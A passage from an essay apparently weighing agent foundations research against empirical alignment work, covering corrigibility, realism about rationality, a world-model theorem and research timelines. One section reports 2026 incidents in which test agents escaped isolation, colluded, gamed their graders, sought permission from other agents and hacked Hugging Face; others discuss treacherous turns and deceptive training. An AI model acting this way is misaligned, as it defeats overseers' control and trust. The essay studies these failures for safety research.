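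Even the 10% assumes that researchers finish most of the theory. Someone who gave them a 20% chance of doing so in time would lower the estimate to 2%.

Dewey still wanted the work funded. Other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect HRAD, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a large difference if it turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand its programme with money alone, whereas other technical safety work took up a lot of his staff's time. And he respected MIRI's researchers enough to think it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his. But he expected most of the value of his funding to come from training more people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and HRAD was poor at attracting them. He concluded that there should be enough HRAD research to keep gathering evidence about whether it applies, and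 to let other researchers come across it and perhaps take it up. MIRI's size at the time seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### Learning to reason from people

Dewey preferred an alternative he called learning to reason from humans, which drew heavily on Paul Christiano's work. In ordinary machine learning, a system learns how to make decisions as a by-product of learning to do something else, such as getting a high score. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning directly, so that each step matched what people had demonstrated or would approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed.

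People's judgement includes rules of thumb and sanity checks as well as logic, so the system could reason sensibly even if nobody had settled which decision theory was correct. Dewey also wanted the system to recognise unfamiliar or dangerous situations and check with people before acting. He thought this approach would cope better with surprises than HRAD, because theorists would not have to notice and formally solve every important problem in advance.

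He gave three reasons for not being more confident. Learned rules might make it much harder to build an aligned system far more capable than a person. Some parts of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary. His arguments were also loose, and few people had studied the subject.

Christiano argued that a system does not have to copy human judgement perfectly, a requirement that would make the approach hopeless. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He pictured the right interpretation of human preferences in the middle of a huge crater of interpretations that are good enough. Developers only have to land somewhere in the crater, because every interpretation in it leads to behaviour such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating him.

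Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, explained why a system that starts out only roughly corrigible might then improve. A corrigible system helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, including any distortions, but a corrigible agent would build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like it to know them better. Christiano compared such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than on a balance beam, which was closer to the usual picture in AI safety.

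Christiano argued that if an agent cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term aims, a slight difference in those aims can make the two adversaries. He therefore wanted agents that act on what the overseer wants now, including the overseer's wish to be able to switch them off. He expected that a system could fairly easily predict that people would object to a deceptive plan, and that developers would see long in advance whether systems could do this.

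### Whether the region survives strong optimisation

Defenders of theory doubt that behaviour good enough in a weak system will stay good enough in a strong one. One reason, described by a commenter on *Corrigibility*, is that a system that searches for the best option using imperfect estimates will tend to pick one it overrates, and the more options it searches, the worse this gets. Suppose every option is really worth nothing, and the system's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten options will seem to be worth about 1.5 on average, and the best of a million about 4.9. The commenter wanted the system to correct for this by being more pessimistic about options it was unsure of, which would work only if it knew how unsure to be.

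Dewey answered that a system that reasons in ways people endorse will not search for extreme options unless people endorse the search. His answer holds as long as developers can get the abilities they want without a powerful search, but he was unsure they could for systems far more capable than people.

Christiano's post also describes Yudkowsky's objection that a system might seem open to correction while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle once it was more intelligent. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a principle simple enough for people to write down and check. Christiano expected training to build openness to correction into the way the system reasoned, so he did not expect the system to treat it as a principle it could reconsider. But he conceded that learned openness was no protection if the learning itself was unreliable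 in new conditions. He also thought there was about a 50–50 chance that a clean concept of corrigibility existed that people could state in advance and that would matter in analysing AI systems.

Jeremy Gillen gives a more recent version of the theorists' reply in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He asks the reader to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builder can fix every leak that appears there, but has to promise the customer that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Most of the difficulty is in working out how the ocean differs from the lake, which requires a theory of waves, corrosion and stress. The storm stands for the situation of an AI system that has helped with many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

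Gillen expects testing to fix the visible problems quickly and then stop helping. When developers see bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train against examples of it, but they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. The system may be unable to warn them, because it doesn't know what goals it will have after years of learning. Developers could keep testing as the system becomes more capable, but it may then recognise the tests. He accepts that better tools for inspecting AI systems would reduce the risk somewhat, but thinks the gains would soon level off.

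Gillen concludes that this way of building advanced AI is almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining flaws that tests would miss and judging how likely each one is, and he admits that this method could make the estimate too high or too low. His ship analogy is a better argument, but shipbuilders use a theory of ships to design ships that survive storms. The analogy is therefore a reason to develop a theory of how trained systems change when conditions change, which a theory of ideal agents might not provide.

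### Realism about rationality

These disputes rest on a disagreement about what kind of thing good reasoning is. Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* traces the usual name for it, "realism about rationality", to Richard Ngo in September 2018. Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact results about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's more basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum, so there may be a simple, powerful theory of it and an ideal way to make decisions. Ngo thought it was more like fitness, because the examples anyone could examine, in people, animals and neural networks,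 were all messy.

One reply was that a general theory can be much simpler than its instances. A theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth, and a theory of intelligence could be simpler than a description of a brain. Another respondent pointed to algorithms, where better ones are often more complicated. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4. The reply was that the simple method already takes a reasonable number of steps, if the exact power of n doesn't matter.

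The exchange about algorithms suggests that both sides could be right. A simple theory may explain how a problem can be solved, while the methods people use in practice are complicated and hard to relate to it. Another commenter compared birds with aeroplanes: a full account of how a bird flies is very complex, but engineers didn't need one to build machines that fly faster and carry more. The comparison is useful to someone who hopes to build an agent from a clean design, but less so to someone who has to understand a trained neural network, which is more like the bird.

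Rice tried to work out which of these disagreements mattered. Leaving aside whether AI safety matters at all, Rice and Manheim summarised the case for giving HRAD priority in a form that can be written like this:

$$\neg M \;\wedge\; \big(\,I \;\vee\; (E \wedge U) \;\vee\; P\,\big)$$

M means that safety research on machine learning is promising. I means that even an inexact theory of rationality would help with alignment. E means that people can find an exact theory, U means that they can use it to align AI, and P means that they can find a theory that predicts what arbitrary agents will do. The logical symbols stand for "not", "and" and "or".

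Ngo's question bears mainly on E and P. Christiano and Shah doubted E because they expected the details of good reasoning to be messy or the theory to remain inexact. Rice and Manheim read Dewey as doubting U, so persuading him that an exact theory exists would not answer his main objection. His preference for learning from humans is a reason to believe M, and if M is true, the case for priority fails regardless of what kind of thing rationality is.

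Rice called a theory "precise" if people can still rely on it two or more steps away from what it directly describes. A commenter on his earlier post thought this missed the point, because every step loses some accuracy and the important thing is whether people can calculate how much. Physicists can use Newton's laws, which are slightly wrong, because they know how wrong the laws are. The commenter's criterion improves on Rice's definition and makes Dewey's worry about approximations more specific. To use HRAD, developers would need to know how far a real system departs from the ideal and how that affects the guarantees.

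Demski, one of the people Ngo's label was meant to fit, wrote that his view of MIRI's research would hardly change even if he gave up realism entirely. A critic then listed three things that MIRI seemed to believe: that people could learn more about ideal agents, that this would let them build AI systems they understood better, and that it would happen in time to affect real systems. Demski agreed with the first, partly agreed with the second and rejected the third. He was betting mostly that M is false, since his view was closer to thinking that current methods were so unlikely to end well that he had to look for something else.

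Ngo later restated the disagreement as being about how much people can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the AI systems they are worried about. He has since come to hold something very close to the realism he criticised, although when somebody asked for an explanation, he could only point to the closest thing he had written. His change of mind is some evidence for realism, because he knew the arguments against it as well as anyone. But it doesn't answer Dewey, who could accept a compact theory of rationality and still ask what it implies about a particular neural network.

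### Whether informative failures came early

Dewey also thought that if people's lack of basic understanding exposed them to many unforeseen problems, some informative failures would probably show up before AI systems could have an extreme impact. Researchers thinking about advanced AI would then notice if HRAD-style understanding could help. He made an exception for "treacherous turns", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. He also allowed that the early failures might be too rare, come too late, or have no clear connection with HRAD.

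The failures did happen. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reported 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments, communicated with each other without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then said their models had also hacked real systems during tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

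People were slower to notice than Dewey had hoped. A team at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI conceded that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

No public analysis seems to trace these failures to a gap HRAD would fill. OpenAI named four patterns behind the July incident: agents cheated to get higher rewards, kept going on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without authorisation and adopted goals from one another. When it looked for the origins in training, it found that complex cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, more monitoring and more alignment training. In NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents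 Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, said his team had followed these challenges "for a very long time".

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this diagnosis, complaining that OpenAI takes the problem to be "mostly prosaic" when it isn't. The causes are not settled. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own investigation in August, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). An agent in training had left the first unauthorised message almost two months before that. METR wants outside researchers to find out whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. This could take months and would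 require access to the training data.

Defenders of HRAD can fairly say that they foresaw this kind of failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their answers. Soares had described much the same thing in 2015 with his example of the breakable box. But experimenters recognised simple versions of the problem about a decade ago without needing a theory of ideal agents, when an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Such a theory might one day help to prevent the problem, but nobody has one that developers could try.

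The July incident was also not a clean test of learning to reason from humans. Dewey wanted people to approve the steps of a system's reasoning, whereas these agents had learned partly from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI was also running them with reduced safeguards, on tasks that called for hacking. Still, the incident counts against the more hopeful parts of Christiano's picture. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised, and carried on. They could predict that people would object, as Christiano had expected, but this didn't stop them. Dewey had hoped that systems would check with people when they were unsure, but some of these agents asked other agents for permission instead. When OpenAI's security team cleared the agents' message board during repairs, the agents set up another within days. The repair was to OpenAI's infrastructure and not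 to the agents' training, but it is a small example of what Gillen fears, a fix that removes a symptom and leaves the cause.

The incidents happened at several companies, so it is hard to blame them on one unusual test. Developers have used human examples and feedback for years, but their systems do not yet behave reliably well enough on long and difficult tasks. Dewey wrote in 2017 that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic that HRAD would help, and more pessimistic about technical alignment research in general. By that standard he should lower his 75%, but he has no such reason to raise his 25%, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were built with machine learning, and he thought HRAD was least likely to fit that kind of system.

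## The case for theory that can be tested on existing systems

Some people accept that a theory of agency is needed before superintelligence, but want theorists to test it on trained AI systems as they develop it. This would partly answer Dewey's doubts about fit and let theorists find their mistakes before anyone relied on the theory.

### Altair and the comparison with string theory

In *Agent foundations*, Altair says he spends his working day reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He could invent experiments that sounded relevant, but only as a formality. Chemists need experiments, he argues, because everyday observation contains too little information to reveal the laws of matter. He thinks decades of living among agents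 have given him enough information about agency, and that he still has to understand it.

In the comments on *Agent foundations*, Nate Showell compared the field to string theory in physics. He argued that researchers in both fields had chosen subjects they couldn't test by experiment. String theorists study extreme energies and the first moments of the universe, and agent foundations researchers, in his view, study idealised superintelligent systems. Showell thought both groups used observable things, such as known particles or existing AI systems, mainly as targets to fit their models to. He saw no predictions from agent foundations about current or near-future AI, and no prospect of experiments later.

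Altair replied that Showell had misunderstood the work, or at least Altair's version of it. He said he was trying to explain agency in general, with a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked to see some predictions, but Altair had none to offer. He told another commenter that he did not yet have a theory ready to check. He had been working on it for a little over three years and would not be surprised to need a few more. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions were realistic, and considered this a form of contact with reality even though he ran no experiments.

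Cole Wyeth, who had worked with Hutter on the repair to AIXI, predicted that a language model would be reasonably good at approximating Solomonoff's ideal predictor from examples in its prompt alone, and apparently it was. He called the evidence very loose and was working on a better example. That might still not satisfy Dewey, who doubted that a description of this kind would be useful even if it were true.

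### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is a more substantial example. It proves that an agent which is good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned an internal model of its surroundings. Whether agents need such a model is an old dispute. In 1991 Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise in agents that simply act and react. Developers have since trained many "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without anyone building a world model into them. The proof implies that these agents must also have learned one if they are capable enough.

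The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The world model is the table of these probabilities.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next time step or eventually. Richens and colleagues join simple goals into sequences and allow a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot's goal, for example, might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

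The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It must also be competent, to a degree set by a failure rate δ. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, for example, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained, and doesn't require it to have consistent preferences.

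Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain outcome. Then somebody who sees only the agent's choices can work out an estimate, P̂, whose error has this limit:

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome that happens half the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 gives an error of at most about 0.075 at a depth of 101 and at most about 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. A much less reliable agent, with a δ of 0.9, needs a depth of 901 to reach the same 0.075 bound. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot about its world if it can maintain a δ of 0.9 on very long tasks.

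The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the limit for the first of these agents is almost 0.005, so the guarantee can hold even if the agent assigns the outcome a probability of zero. This is a serious gap for safety, because the rare outcome may be the disastrous one.

### How to extract the model

The extraction works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a button in a room sometimes opens a door, and an outsider wants to know how often. The outsider gives the agent a choice of two goals. Both require pressing the button 100 times, but in one the door must open at most r times, and in the other it must open more than r times. The agent has to show which goal it chose by its first action, such as turning left or right.

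If r is 0, the agent should almost always choose "more than r", and if r is 100, only "at most r" is possible. The outsider raises r step by step and notes where the agent switches. If the door opens 30% of the time, an ideal agent switches when r reaches 30, because 30 is the median number of openings in 100 presses. The outsider has learned the probability to within about one percentage point without looking at the door or inside the agent. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces the whole model.

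Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at goals that concern only the next step, but has no guaranteed ability at longer ones, nobody can extract even a rough model of its environment from its choices. Their result also improves on the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. That theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a system's controller follows a fixed rule, which might be to do the same thing in every state. People often cite it, however, as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of that system.

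### The experiment and an extension

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount, and used goals of depth 10 to 600.

| Training steps | Mean error at depth 10 | Mean error at depth 100 | Mean error at depth 600 |
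|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more with the well-trained agents, because questioning an agent can only reveal what it has learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action 100 times on average. An estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience.

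The agents also failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition of competence at every goal. The extraction still worked well when they did well on average, which is encouraging because real systems are unlikely to meet the condition either. But these agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned a model from its training data and planned with it. The extraction method had no access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of the method. However, it does not test the more surprising claim that agents trained without a model acquire one, for which the evidence is the proof. The method also needs a list of the world's states, which is easy to provide for 20 states but much harder for the places where people use AI agents.

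In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the assumptions. The agent may choose partly at random, and it need not see which state it is in. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two goals by coin toss would achieve at least half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for agents that don't choose at random, whereas the original proof used goals with enormous numbers of alternatives.

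The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Success depends on the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After the first choice, the best agent for these goals can move at random until it succeeds, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if there were one. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

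### What the theorem leaves open about goals

Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning uses a world model and a goal to determine what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model. The new method infers the world model from the agent's behaviour and goals.

The goals are therefore an input. The outsider gives the agent one goal after another and assumes that it pursues each competently. The theorem gives no information about what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal, whether it might acquire a goal its developers did not intend, or whether it would accept correction. An agent could have an excellent world model and use it for any purpose. Richens and colleagues don't even claim that the agent uses the model to plan, only that its choices contain the information in the model.

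They do suggest a use in safety research. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI require an accurate model of the world, so that people can check a plan before the AI carries it out. Developers who can't build such a model might be able to extract it from the agent, and it would improve as the agent became more capable. The extracted model describes how the world works, to within the error limit, but someone checking for deception would also want to know what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same method can recover the agent's beliefs if it acts competently as judged by those beliefs, though this result assumes that the agent has a world model.

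Other researchers have already used this kind of result in work on making AI more capable. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate AI agents' environments, cites a 2025 proof that general agents must have learned world models as a reason to work on such models. So a theorem about agents in general can influence the development of real systems within a year or so. This is close to the danger Wei Dai warned of, that theoretical work might speed up AI.

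### Learning theory and the Alignment Project

A theorem about finished agents can't explain how training produces them. The UK government's AI Security Institute is funding research on this and other questions through its Alignment Project. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, the project aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try.

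UK AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out a research agenda for a theory that describes neural network training with a few measurable quantities. Developers could then tell during training how a network is developing and intervene if it is likely to become deceptive. They control only a few settings, such as the size of each adjustment and the training data, yet these help determine what billions of parameters end up doing. Two training runs with the same architecture may produce one network that memorises its examples and another that finds a general rule.

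Another question on the agenda is why networks generalise as they do. Infinitely many rules fit any set of training examples but can give different outputs on other inputs. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture, its training method and the order of its data. A theory of these biases would address the problem behind Gillen's ship analogy. Researchers could also test such a theory with little compute. For example, they could train small networks to check a claim that a certain measurement predicts when a network will stop memorising and start to generalise.

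UK AISI's agenda includes agent foundations as an area of its own. UK AISI asks for a formal account of agents that have limited computation, learn as they go and are part of their environment, which is close to the problem of embedded agency. But it also wants learning guarantees that apply to agents that can run on today's largest hardware, and it links some of the theory to experiments. For example, it proposes using part of Kosoy's work to detect when two parts of a network begin to treat each other as separate agents. Researchers would then try to prevent this and test the fix on models they had deliberately made misaligned.

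The Alignment Project began in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications for its first round. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In one project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They plan to test it at a meaningful scale and find out whether it can steer networks towards aligned solutions, even where misaligned ones are simpler.

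These are plans, and the announcement reports no findings from them. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar funding programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth, who wants a theory that predicts what arbitrary agents will do, also hopes to connect theory with trained systems. His work on natural abstractions starts from the hypothesis that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts, because some ways of summarising the world are much more useful than others. For example, predicting how a gas will behave requires knowing its temperature, while the position of one molecule is almost useless. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should be able to find familiar concepts inside neural networks that nobody designed to contain them. They might then be able to define a goal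 in terms of those concepts, which the designer of the diamond-making machine could not do.

The hypothesis is easier to test than most of HRAD, but Wentworth has had trouble turning his theory into something practical. In the discussion of *Agent foundations*, a now-anonymous critic recalled that Wentworth had once called it "a potential red flag" that theory was moving faster than expected while practice lagged, though the gap was small then and he wasn't too worried. By the critic's account, Wentworth tried to close the gap quickly two years later by developing a practical product, and failed. The critic also accused him of holding on to a model of human values that others had shown to be incompatible with reality.

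This is one hostile account, and a product can fail for many reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. But Wentworth's remark is a sensible warning to any theorist who hopes to apply the work later. He had said in advance what would worry him, so someone else could hold him to it.

### Whether theory should make early predictions

People who want theory first object to all such programmes. They argue that theorists who have to show early results on existing systems will choose questions those systems can answer, and these may not be the questions that matter for a superintelligence. Altair thinks current models lack the phenomenon he wants to understand, so with that requirement he would end up studying something else.

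The theorem on world models gives this objection some support. Its agent is separate from its world, much as AIXI is, and never has to reason about itself or a successor. These simplifications helped Richens and colleagues prove a definite result and test it, but they also leave out most of what makes embedded agency difficult.

The anonymous critic answered that nobody can tell an untested framework from a wrong one. For every mathematical model that captures something important about a complicated system, a vast number of similar-looking models don't. All of them may be consistent, and a theorist can prove theorems in any of them, so proofs don't help a theorist choose between them. The critic accepted that most experiments come to nothing, because their purpose is to rule out bad theories. A theorist who never runs experiments can keep working on a bad theory indefinitely.

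The critic also thought that Altair had more to study than he admitted. People are generally intelligent and behave like agents in some respects but not others, and AI models are easy to experiment on. Finding out where the description of an agent fits them and where it doesn't would require new data. And if a theory implies nothing about either people or current AI, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first very powerful systems. Soares himself expects the first artificial minds to be made of badly connected parts, with no clearly separate goal.

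The critic has the stronger argument on the need for tests, and Altair doesn't really dispute it, since he intends to apply his theory once he has one. They disagree about when. Three years is a short time for basic research, and demanding experiments before there is a theory to test would produce the box-ticking that Altair dislikes. But without a deadline, a lack of predictions could never count against the work. His reason for not studying current models has also weakened since he gave it in August 2025. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following July pursued a goal for days and organised themselves to do it. They may still lack much of what he means by agency, but it is harder to argue that a theory of agency would have nothing to explain in them.

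Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, had first thought that if someone proved a surprising theorem about a class of agents that includes people, researchers should check it on people. Altair's comparison with the theory of computation persuaded him that pure thought might be enough. But he thought agency might equally resemble the complex systems in biology, where observation often has to come first. His example was Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's size to how much energy it uses. Biologists had measured this relationship long before anyone derived it mathematically from the way bodies distribute resources. Bagiński thought it was an open question whether agency is more like computation or these biological systems, and that theorists could not settle it in advance.

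## The case for unfinished theory when time is short

If a theory of agency needs decades of work and companies build superintelligence within a few years, the theory will come too late to help, even if it fits real AI systems perfectly. MIRI's own leaders eventually lost hope of finishing in time. Some defenders of the research reply that nobody knows how much time is left, so a few people should plan for having plenty. Others reply that theorists don't have to finish, because AI systems may be able to continue the work.

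### What the bet is worth

A simple way to value a research bet is to multiply the stakes by the chance of success at each step:

$$V = S \times P_{\text{finish}} \times P_{\text{apply}} \times P_{\text{use}}$$

The expected value of agent foundations research is the value of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by three probabilities: that somebody finishes the theory in time, that the finished theory applies to the systems companies build, and that the companies use it if it does. The research is worth doing if its expected value is larger than that of the best other work the same people could do.

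The numbers in this example are made up, except for Dewey's final estimate of a 10% chance that the finished theory would apply. Suppose avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1,000,000 points, and a team of theorists working without AI has a 1% chance of finishing in the few years available. If the theory also has a 50% chance of being useful to companies in practice, their work on it is worth 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 500 points. If the same people could lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point through empirical research, that would be worth 1,000 points, and they should do that instead. If they had decades and a 20% chance of finishing, their work on the theory would be worth 10,000 points.

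Doubling the stakes in this example doubles the value of both the theoretical and the empirical research, so high stakes give no reason to prefer one to the other, though people sometimes cite them to defend unlikely bets. The formula leaves out anything a half-finished theory might contribute and any harm the research might do by speeding up AI.

### A portfolio for uncertain timelines

Forecasts of powerful AI differ by decades. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later date from experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed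 in spring 2026. Their median was 2050 for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute's standard is demanding.

Even if powerful AI will probably arrive soon, most of the expected value of theory can come from the chance that it arrives later. Suppose the theorists in the example have a 90% chance of getting only a few years and a 10% chance of getting decades. The short timeline contributes 450 points to the expected value of their work and the long one contributes 1,000, for a total of 1,450, which is higher than the expected value of the empirical research.

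David Manheim, who worked with Rice on the justifications for HRAD, accused people of treating the outcome they think most likely as if it were certain. In a comment on Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), he added that superintelligence could be a long way off even if near-human-level AI arrives soon. Methods that align the first systems might not work on superintelligence, but theorists would have the time in between to find better methods.

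The value of the alternative also depends on the person. A gifted mathematician who would be mediocre at training neural networks gives up little by working on theory. If that person's empirical research would be worth only 300 points, even the 500-point bet is the better choice. This argument has weakened as more mathematical work on real systems has become available, such as the learning theory that UK AISI wants to fund.

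Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that different teams should start from different assumptions, because nobody knows how advanced AI will be designed. Some of the research would turn out to be useless, but at least one team would be more likely to be right. Researchers who expect future systems to resemble present ones have good reason to test present ones. Without that expectation, they have more reason to work from first principles. Safety researchers in industry tended to expect more similarity than MIRI did. Krakovna called MIRI's work somewhat controversial, but thought it useful because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

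Krakovna asked only for coverage of reasonable assumptions, so rarity alone does not make an assumption worth exploring. Events since 2017 have made it less reasonable to expect advanced AI to be very different from machine learning. She predicted that if general AI came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, it would game those rewards in cleverer ways than the systems of the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit that prediction well. Her argument also doesn't establish how much of the portfolio any one approach should get. She listed other neglected assumptions, such as AI built from many separate modules, and research on those would need the same funding.

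Some people accept that timelines are uncertain but think everyone should plan for short ones, because the danger would be greater and fewer people would have worked on it, so an extra person would make the most difference. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, argues that this overlooks how people could use more time to gather resources and understand the problem better. It compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a major source of people and money for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six.

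Forethought also estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a handful of people are less likely to end up with power. So a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case might have to cut it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage this, and should therefore concentrate on short timelines. It thinks funders have more leverage if AI takes longer, because they need time to find good uses for large sums.

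Agent foundations researchers don't fit neatly into either group. They can start immediately, but their results come late, so they would struggle to do more good in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case. Forethought's reasoning therefore points them towards longer timelines. It also gives them a reason not to wait, since postponing slow work sometimes means losing something.

### Handing the work to AI systems

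Nesov defended theory without relying on long timelines. He expected AI systems to start doing alignment research at some point, perhaps soon, and people would then have to decide what the systems should work on. People can direct them well only towards research they already understand fairly well themselves. Even "hopelessly incomplete research agendas" could therefore go into the instructions for AI systems that do research. Without these agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because research such as interpretability has a better chance of being useful in the short term anyway.

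Handing the work off to AI systems changes the calculation, though by less than it first seems. Suppose AI systems have a 20% chance of finishing the theory in time if they start from the team's notes, and a 12% chance if they start from nothing. The team can take credit only for the difference of eight percentage points, so with the other numbers unchanged, its work is worth 4,000 points.

| Fictional case | How much the team raises the chance of a finished theory | Value in points |
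|---|---|---|
| Decades left, human labour alone | 20 percentage points | 10,000 |
| A few years left, human labour alone | 1 percentage point | 500 |
| A few years left, with a hand-off | 8 percentage points | 4,000 |
| A few years left, empirical research instead | None | 1,000 |

The case for leaving unfinished theory to AI systems depends mostly on how much the head start helps. If the systems would do just as well from nothing, the notes are useless, however capable the systems are. A commenter on Nesov's post compared the situation to research on ageing, where people should collect data now so that AI can use it later. A head start is especially useful there, because no AI can go back and measure the same people over the last thirty years. Theorists produce very little that an AI couldn't recreate later. A fast enough AI could repeat ten years of their reasoning in a few weeks, so their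 most useful contribution would be judgement about which questions matter.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied to Nesov that short timelines probably make this kind of research about ten times less useful, though he gave no calculation. In the example, that would reduce the 10,000 points to 1,000, the same as empirical research. Segerie agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but asked how much better, since its author could have spent the time monitoring existing systems or working on policy. He argued that if current agent foundations research is misguided, handing it over could entrench bad ideas, and that it might be better to give AI systems less guidance of higher quality. He also suspected that researchers who had invested years in theory were looking for a reason to carry on. That may be true of some of them, but it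 doesn't affect whether Nesov is right.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

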